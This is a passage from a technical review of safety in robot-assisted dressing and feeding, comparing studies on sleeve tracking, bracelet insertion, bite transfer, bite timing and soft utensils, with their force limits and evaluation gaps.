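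The people in the demonstrations kept still, so separate software handles movement. It finds the strip of bare arm just ahead of the sleeve and measures how it shifts from one image to the next. The robot then moves its planned positions by the same amount, up to a limit that prevents sudden jumps. If someone's forearm rises by 3 centimetres, the gripper's path rises with it. The robot makes these corrections more than 50 times a second, while Hao and colleagues' system works in one-second steps.

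Nine volunteers, three women and six men, tried a vest, a shirt and a windbreaker while making six kinds of movement. The sleeve covered 88 percent of the arm on average. The paper reports this as the average over all 252 trials, but those trials were divided among several methods, and it also reports 36 trials per method.

The evidence for the motion tracking is mixed. Only the windbreaker benefited, with coverage rising from 50 percent without tracking to 83 percent with it. Coverage fell slightly for the vest (from 93 to 92 percent) and the shirt (from 92 to 89 percent). It also fell from 60 to 50 percent when participants reached out to take an object. The 36 trials were spread over six movements, so each of these figures rests on about six attempts. A further test, with 150 trials, is more convincing about speed. Performance dropped clearly only when the arm swung 80 to 100 centimetres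 almost once a second, much more than most people would move while getting dressed.

The policy receives no force readings. The safety threshold for force at the tool was 120 newtons, eight times the level at which the 2023 force-constrained system stopped. A sleeve caught on a finger could pull very hard before the force reached that threshold. Participants rated the system well for comfort, but they could speak up or move with the sleeve. A robot dressing someone who can't do either needs a much lower limit, even if it follows the arm well.

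### Openings that barely fit

Gloves, socks and tight cuffs leave little room for error compared with a cardigan sleeve. Tsukakoshi, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Geometry-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Close-Fitting Wearable Insertion*, using a soft bracelet with an opening of about 10 by 6 centimetres. A two-armed robot has to pass the bracelet over all five fingers and leave it around the wrist.

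The robot learned the task with PPO, and its only information about the cloth was a few points on the opening. The policy receives 103 numbers, which cover the robot's joints and the relative positions of the hand and bracelet. It outputs commands for 17 joints, 14 in the arms and 3 in the torso. Cameras can measure the same points on a real bracelet, so the policy depends less on the simulator's model of the material.

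The reward has three parts: aligning the bracelet with the little finger (weight 10), aligning it with the thumb (20) and bringing it to the wrist (200). The large wrist term could tempt the robot to pull before the fingers are inside, which makes the opening collapse. A gate therefore multiplies the wrist term by

$$g = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i/\tau}}$$

where $m_i$ is how far finger $i$ lies inside the edges of the opening, and $\tau$ is 1 centimetre. With all five fingers 3 centimetres inside, the gate is 0.95. With all five 3 centimetres outside, it is 0.05, and the wrist term can earn at most about 9.5, less than either alignment term.

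In simulation, the full method succeeded in 84.7 percent of trials, compared with 60.7 percent without the gate. It still worked with moderate changes in the hand's position or angle, but success fell to 52 percent when both changed by larger amounts at once. The robot, running at half speed, succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on a physical mannequin hand. It sometimes overshot, snagged a finger or twisted the opening.

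This is an early result about accuracy, with no evidence yet about safety. Neither the reward nor the inputs include force, no person has worn the bracelet, and the hand was always still. Tsukakoshi and colleagues say the policy will need force information before it can help people.

### What speaks for each approach

The systems differ too much in garments and movements for their coverage figures to rank them.

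| System | Who or what the robot dressed | Garments | Arm | Result | Force on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 17 volunteers aged 19 to 29, 425 trials | Vest, gown, three cardigans | Still | 86% of the arm | No force input |
| Sun and colleagues, 2023 | 10 volunteers aged 19 to 36, 80 trials | Gown, cardigan | Still | 81% of the arm | Predicted force limited to 5.4 N, stop at 15 N |
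| Hao and colleagues, 2025 | 12 volunteers aged 21 to 39, 168 trials | Two with long, narrow sleeves | Moving | 85% of the arm | Force input and penalty, stop at 18 N |
| *Dressing in Motion*, 2026 | 9 volunteers, 36 trials | Vest, shirt, windbreaker | Moving | 88% of the arm | No force input, threshold of 120 N |
| Tsukakoshi and colleagues, 2026 | Mannequin hand, 20 trials | Bracelet | Still | 15 of 20 trials | No force input |

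According to Tsukakoshi and colleagues, demonstrations on real hardware avoid the errors of simulated cloth but cover only the positions and openings that the demonstrator tried. Reinforcement learning explores far more positions, but in a simulator whose weakest part is its cloth. They argue that the choice between the two methods matters less than what information about the garment the policy receives, because a policy that relies on the full simulated mesh also inherits the simulator's mistakes.

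The learned force model has the clearest safety advantage because its force limit is explicit, and a caregiver could lower it for someone with fragile skin without retraining the policy. Fine-tuning handles moving arms better, but it builds the trade-off between force and progress into the network, where it is harder to adjust. A force model could also check the actions of a fine-tuned policy, but it would need training data from moving arms and would have to run much more often than once a second.

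None of the four studies with volunteers describes its participants as people who need help getting dressed. Hao and colleagues chose large arm movements partly to represent tremor, spasticity and changes in posture, but a healthy person waving an arm can still relax it when the sleeve pulls. All four studies began with the arm held where the robot could reach it. Someone with a weak or stiff shoulder may be unable to hold an arm out for the 40 to 60 seconds a sleeve takes. The robot would then have to lift and support the arm while dressing it, which adds a second contact with its own limits on force and joint angle.

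## Feeding a person

A fork touches a person much more briefly than a sleeve does, but it touches the teeth, the tongue and sometimes the back of the mouth. Feeding research has gone further than dressing research in involving people who need the help, some of them at home. The robots that fed them used hand-written control and models trained on labelled examples, with very little reinforcement learning.

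### The five steps of a bite

| Step | Main hazards | Signals | Usual safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up food | The fork hits the plate hard or takes too large a piece | Force on the fork, camera image of the plate | Force threshold, lowest permitted height, food cut in advance |
| Approach | The arm hits the person or aims at someone else's face | Head position, unexpected load on the motors | Permitted zone for the head, stop on collision |
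| Wait for readiness | Food arrives while the person is chewing, talking or coughing | Open mouth, button, nod, chewing movements | No transfer without a signal |
| Transfer | The fork strikes a tooth, presses on the tongue or jabs during a spasm | Force on the fork, position of the mouth | Compliant control, soft or breakaway fork |
| Withdraw | The fork leaves too early or drags against closed teeth | Change in force when the person bites | Wait for the bite, then retreat gently |

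In an outside-mouth transfer, the robot stops a few centimetres from the lips and the person leans forward. People who can't lean forward need an inside-mouth transfer, in which the robot places the food between their teeth.

Of the risks in feeding, choking has the weakest safeguards. A robot can delay the next bite until the person stops chewing, but that doesn't confirm that they have swallowed safely. An open mouth doesn't always mean the person is ready for another bite either, because people also open their mouths to talk and cough.

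### What simulated feeding leaves out

Erickson and colleagues reported success rates of up to 99 percent in Assistive Gym, where small spheres represent food. The feeding task covers only the approach and a simple version of the transfer. The robot doesn't have to pick up food, wait for someone to finish a sentence, recognize a bite or take the spoon out.

The simulated head is also rigid, so a policy can't learn how lips give way or how a tongue pushes back. Some hand-designed planners make similar simplifications. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) treats the mouth as a rigid elliptical tube and the food as a rigid object. Six users without disabilities preferred its planner's movements to a fixed pose, but the planner rules out paths that a soft mouth would allow.

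*Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) adds soft tissue and a moving jaw to the simulation so that researchers can study the forces between spoon and mouth. According to the paper, little research has simulated this kind of contact. Until such models match measurements from real mouths, a high success rate in simulation is weak evidence that bite transfer, the most dangerous step, is safe.

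### Reacting to contact inside the mouth

*In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) divides the transfer into entry and exit, with a separate controller for each. The robot switches from entry to exit when it detects a bite. If it treats any contact as a bite, a bump against the lip can make it withdraw the fork with the food still on it.

Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024), in *Feel the Bite*, developed a robot that distinguishes four kinds of contact: an accidental bump on the way into the mouth, a push from the tongue, a spasm and a bite. Some people use the tongue to guide food to the side where they can chew, so a robot that resists the push or retreats from it can't feed them properly.

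The fork hides much of the mouth from a camera on the robot's wrist, so the researchers mounted one camera above the fork and another below it. They trained a network on photographs of faces with utensils drawn over them, using labels that an existing face-tracking network had produced from the original photographs. The typical error in locating the mouth was 3.7 millimetres, compared with 83 and 110 millimetres for two methods from earlier feeding robots. But the test used only two people, and the reference positions also came from the existing network, so the actual error could be larger.

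The robot uses cameras to update its estimate of the mouth's position five to ten times a second. If a spasm moves the head at 30 centimetres per second, the mouth travels 3 to 6 centimetres between updates. The cameras can therefore guide the fork, but the updates are too slow to stop it from injuring the mouth when the head moves suddenly.

The robot recognizes contact by classifying camera data and force readings from the first tenth of a second with a support vector machine, a method that learns boundaries between labelled categories. Six people without disabilities acted out the 3,072 contacts used to train it. Hand-written rules then choose between two compliant controllers. One moves the fork towards the preferred spot in the mouth or, after a bite, towards a position outside it. The other minimizes the force on the fork, so that the fork moves with the tongue or a spasm.

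The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| New contacts from people in the training data | 0.90 |
| A person not in the training data | 0.87 |
| New people in less scripted sessions | 0.72 |
| The same sessions, after about 10 examples of each contact from each person | 0.77 |

A robot that mistakes a spasm for a bite starts to pull the fork out while the head is still moving, so the arm has to be compliant before its classifier identifies the movement.

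In a comparison with 14 volunteers without disabilities, the robot pressed much harder during a simulated spasm when it kept moving towards its goal than when it switched to minimizing force. The result supports the choice of controller, but the researchers told the robot which kind of contact was occurring, so the comparison doesn't show how often the robot would choose correctly by itself.

The full system then fed 13 people with conditions such as multiple sclerosis, cerebral palsy and spinal cord injury. Nine couldn't lean forward to take a bite. One could bite only with the left molars, and another had strong gag and bite reflexes and little control of the jaw. Participants generally rated the robot as safe and comfortable, although one found it slightly too fast and another found it too slow.

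### FEAST and six meals at home

Most feeding research tests single components in laboratories, as Nanavati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) built a system for whole meals. Its seven-joint arm, mounted on a wheelchair or stand, switches between a fork, a cup with a straw and a soft mouth wiper.

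In interviews, 21 people who need help with eating made 46 types of request for changes to a feeding robot's behaviour. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it came close to the head. Another had a breathing tube in the neck and needed to eat slowly, so a request about speed can be a medical requirement as well as a preference.

Engineers wrote each of FEAST's skills as a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions, and left some settings for users to change. For picking up food, users can set the speed to low, medium or high, have the robot wait between 5 and 100 seconds before it continues, and choose whether it asks for confirmation. When a user types or says a request, a large language model translates it into new settings. Ordinary software then checks that each value is within its permitted range. The language model can add only three kinds of step: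 a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat from a posture that the researchers have tested.

These checks limit the harm from mistakes but don't prevent them. When one user asked to confirm the end of each sip with a button, the language model also applied the change to the fork and the wiper. The user had to question the system and rephrase the request several times to correct the error.

FEAST also has safeguards that don't depend on the language model:

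- The robot stops if it detects a head outside the zone where it expects the user's, for example a caregiver's face behind the wheelchair.
- When the arm isn't in compliant mode, it compares the measured load on its joints with the load that a model predicts, and treats a mismatch as a collision.
- For inside-mouth transfer, the arm switches to a compliant controller that runs about 1,000 times a second.
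- The fork's holder has a weak point that breaks under excessive force.
- The user and the experimenter each have an emergency stop button, and a separate program stops the robot if a sensor or button fails.

The breakable holder disconnects the person from the robot's arm, but it leaves the fork's tip in the mouth. Someone who can't pull it out by hand or spit it out would still need a caregiver nearby.

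#### Results with two users

In January 2025, two people used FEAST at home over five days. One has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to eat. The other has a spinal cord injury and needs food placed inside the mouth. Each had three meals: one focused on eating, one in front of the television and one with company. One of the six meals was a protein shake.

In the five meals with solid food, the robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts (87 percent) and completed 70 of 76 transfers (92 percent). Both users finished their food or ate until they were full, because the robot could usually try again after a failed attempt. Experimenters intervened 18 times, 11 of them because of a damaged marker on the cup's handle or a recurring network fault.

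Some failures came from rules that didn't suit the person. The robot treated a nod as the end of a sip, but the user with multiple sclerosis tipped her head down as she leaned towards the straw, so the robot took the drink away too soon. She switched to a button. After some failed transfers, the robot returned to the plate with food still on the fork. The users then told it to skewer an empty part of the plate so it would offer the same piece again.

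Both users said that FEAST gave them more control and independence than their human caregivers did. But they were co-authors who had worked with the researchers since 2022, so new users might find the system harder to use. Even if none of the 76 transfers caused an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 3.9 percent per transfer.

### Choosing the moment

Timing is harder when the user eats with other people. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) argues that a feeding robot must fit the flow of conversation and the behaviour of the group. In FEAST's social meals, the user with the spinal cord injury replaced the ordinary open-mouth signal with holding their mouth open for a long time, because talking would have set off the robot.

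A robot can also learn when to offer food. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) describes a system that predicts bite timing during meals with other people. The system depends on three cameras and a set of microphones in the middle of the table. Once it predicts a bite, the robot completes the approach.

Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLE*, moved the sensors onto the user. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses picks up head movement and chewing, and a microphone against the throat picks up speech and swallowing. Every half second, a small neural network predicts $\hat{y}$, the number of seconds until the next bite. The robot moves forward if

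$$\hat{y} \le \tau$$

and otherwise stops. The user chooses $\tau$, the assertiveness threshold, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the network predicts 5 seconds, a robot with $\tau$ at 4 waits and one with $\tau$ at 6 moves forward.

The network learned from recordings of 14 people without motor impairments by supervised learning, fitting its predictions to known answers. Its predictions for new people were off by 2.8 seconds on average, only a little better than the 3.3 seconds from always guessing the average time. With $\tau$ at 6 seconds, 67 percent of the robot's decisions matched those of people who had controlled the robot themselves. A robot that never moved would have matched about 60 percent, since one that always moved forward would have matched 40.

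The network is therefore a weak predictor, but Padmanabha and colleagues note that several moments can be acceptable for the same bite. The robot also has many chances to correct itself during an approach. The researchers tested WAFFLE with 15 new volunteers without motor impairments, who took three bites with each method in each setting. The table shows how many volunteers judged the timing appropriate.

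| Setting | Every 45 seconds | When the mouth opens | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Eating with a companion | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

WAFFLE had no clear lead in these counts, but 13 of the 15 volunteers ranked it first overall. They also reported less physical effort than with the open-mouth signal.

In the test, the robot stopped when some people opened their mouths to receive the approaching food. The sensors probably registered the movement as talking or chewing. For the next study, the researchers made the robot complete the transfer once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth, whatever the network predicted.

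This change fixes the interruption but removes one protection at the most sensitive point. The loss may be small, because at 10 centimetres per second the fork covers those 5 centimetres in half a second, which is the time between two predictions. Faster safeguards, such as FEAST's compliant control, have to protect the person if they cough or turn their head at the last moment.

Two people with motor impairments then used WAFFLE with FEAST's robot at home. A 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury tried only the least assertive setting and kept it. A 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis tried three settings and chose the most assertive. Each ate six bites alone and six with company. Both judged the timing appropriate, and the robot paused when the woman sneezed. Their opposite choices support making the threshold adjustable, but 24 bites are too few to show how the system handles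 rarer events such as choking.

### Safety built into the utensil

A utensil's design can prevent some accidents regardless of what the robot's policy does. Leao, Brotherson and colleagues (2026) describe one such utensil in *A Pivot-Based Kirigami Utensil for Hand-Held and Robot-Assisted Feeding*. Its bowl is a soft sheet with a pattern of cuts that curls around the food when stretched. On a robot, a small motor opens and closes the utensil like a pair of pliers. The parts cost about $103.

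Because the sheet encloses the food, the robot can tilt or jerk the utensil with less risk of a spill. People had to eat around a metal wire in an earlier version, but now only the soft sheet enters the mouth. The food has to fit inside the sheet, and soup requires a version without holes.

A hand-held version costs about $1.57 to print and suits people who can move their own arms but have a tremor. Five residents of a home for adults with disabilities helped improve it. They could squeeze it shut but had trouble letting go, so the researchers added an elastic band that reopens it. In later studies, adults with disabilities and older people with Parkinson's disease said it prevented spills better than other utensils.

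This kind of hardware also simplifies the reward, because the policy no longer has to balance gentle contact against keeping a spoon level. The robot still needs a force limit, because a soft tip can't protect the person from an arm that keeps pushing.

### Learned and engineered control

The learned parts of these systems mostly recognize or predict something, while hand-written rules determine how the arm responds.

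| Part | How it works |
|---|---|
| Locating the mouth | Neural network that learned from labelled images |
| Recognizing contact in the mouth | Support vector machine that learned from labelled contacts |
| Responding to contact | Hand-written switch between two controllers |
| Recognizing food and choosing the next bite in FEAST | Pretrained vision and language models |
| Moving the fork through food in FEAST | Hand-written skills, adjusted to the camera image |
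| Changing FEAST's settings | Language model, with fixed checks on its output |
| Timing bites in WAFFLE | Neural network with supervised learning, and a threshold the user sets |

Feeding robots come closest to reinforcement learning when they pick up food. *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System*, by Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues, describes a robot that adapts to unfamiliar foods through online learning, which means it improves from its own attempts. Trial and error is sensible here because the fork is over the plate and a failure usually wastes only a piece of food.

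The case for more reinforcement learning is strongest for timing bites and adapting to the person. A bite offered too early can make someone rush the next one. Reinforcement learning can account for this because its reward covers the whole meal, whereas supervised learning that predicts one bite at a time does not. It could also find responses to contact that are intermediate between those of the two controllers in the inside-mouth system.

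The main obstacle is a lack of data, because trial and error with a real person would take years of meals and could hurt the person. Large datasets from other robots offer limited help because, as Wu and colleagues point out, most contain no people.

Engineered control is also easier to inspect. A therapist can read that a robot waits 30 seconds between bites and change the number, but can't find that rule in a neural network's weights. A readable rule can still work badly, as when FEAST's nod rule caused the robot to take the drink away too early.

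Giving the robot less to learn avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose it had to learn only which of WAFFLE's five assertiveness levels suits a person, and lost reward whenever the person stopped it or had to wait. Ten bites at each level would take little more than a day of meals, and every level would have the same force limits. Even so, the learning would have to work better than letting the person choose a level, which took the two home users at most three tries.

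Learned timing has more to offer people who can't choose a setting or press a button. *Human-Robot Commensality* notes that triggering each bite by hand is difficult for people with cognitive disabilities. Timing errors are also hardest to detect in this group. Someone with dementia may stop chewing while food is still in the mouth, and a robot that has learned to treat the end of chewing as a sign of readiness would then offer another bite. None of the studies of inside-mouth transfer, FEAST or WAFFLE was designed to test this group, so a caregiver would still need to confirm that the mouth is empty before each bite.
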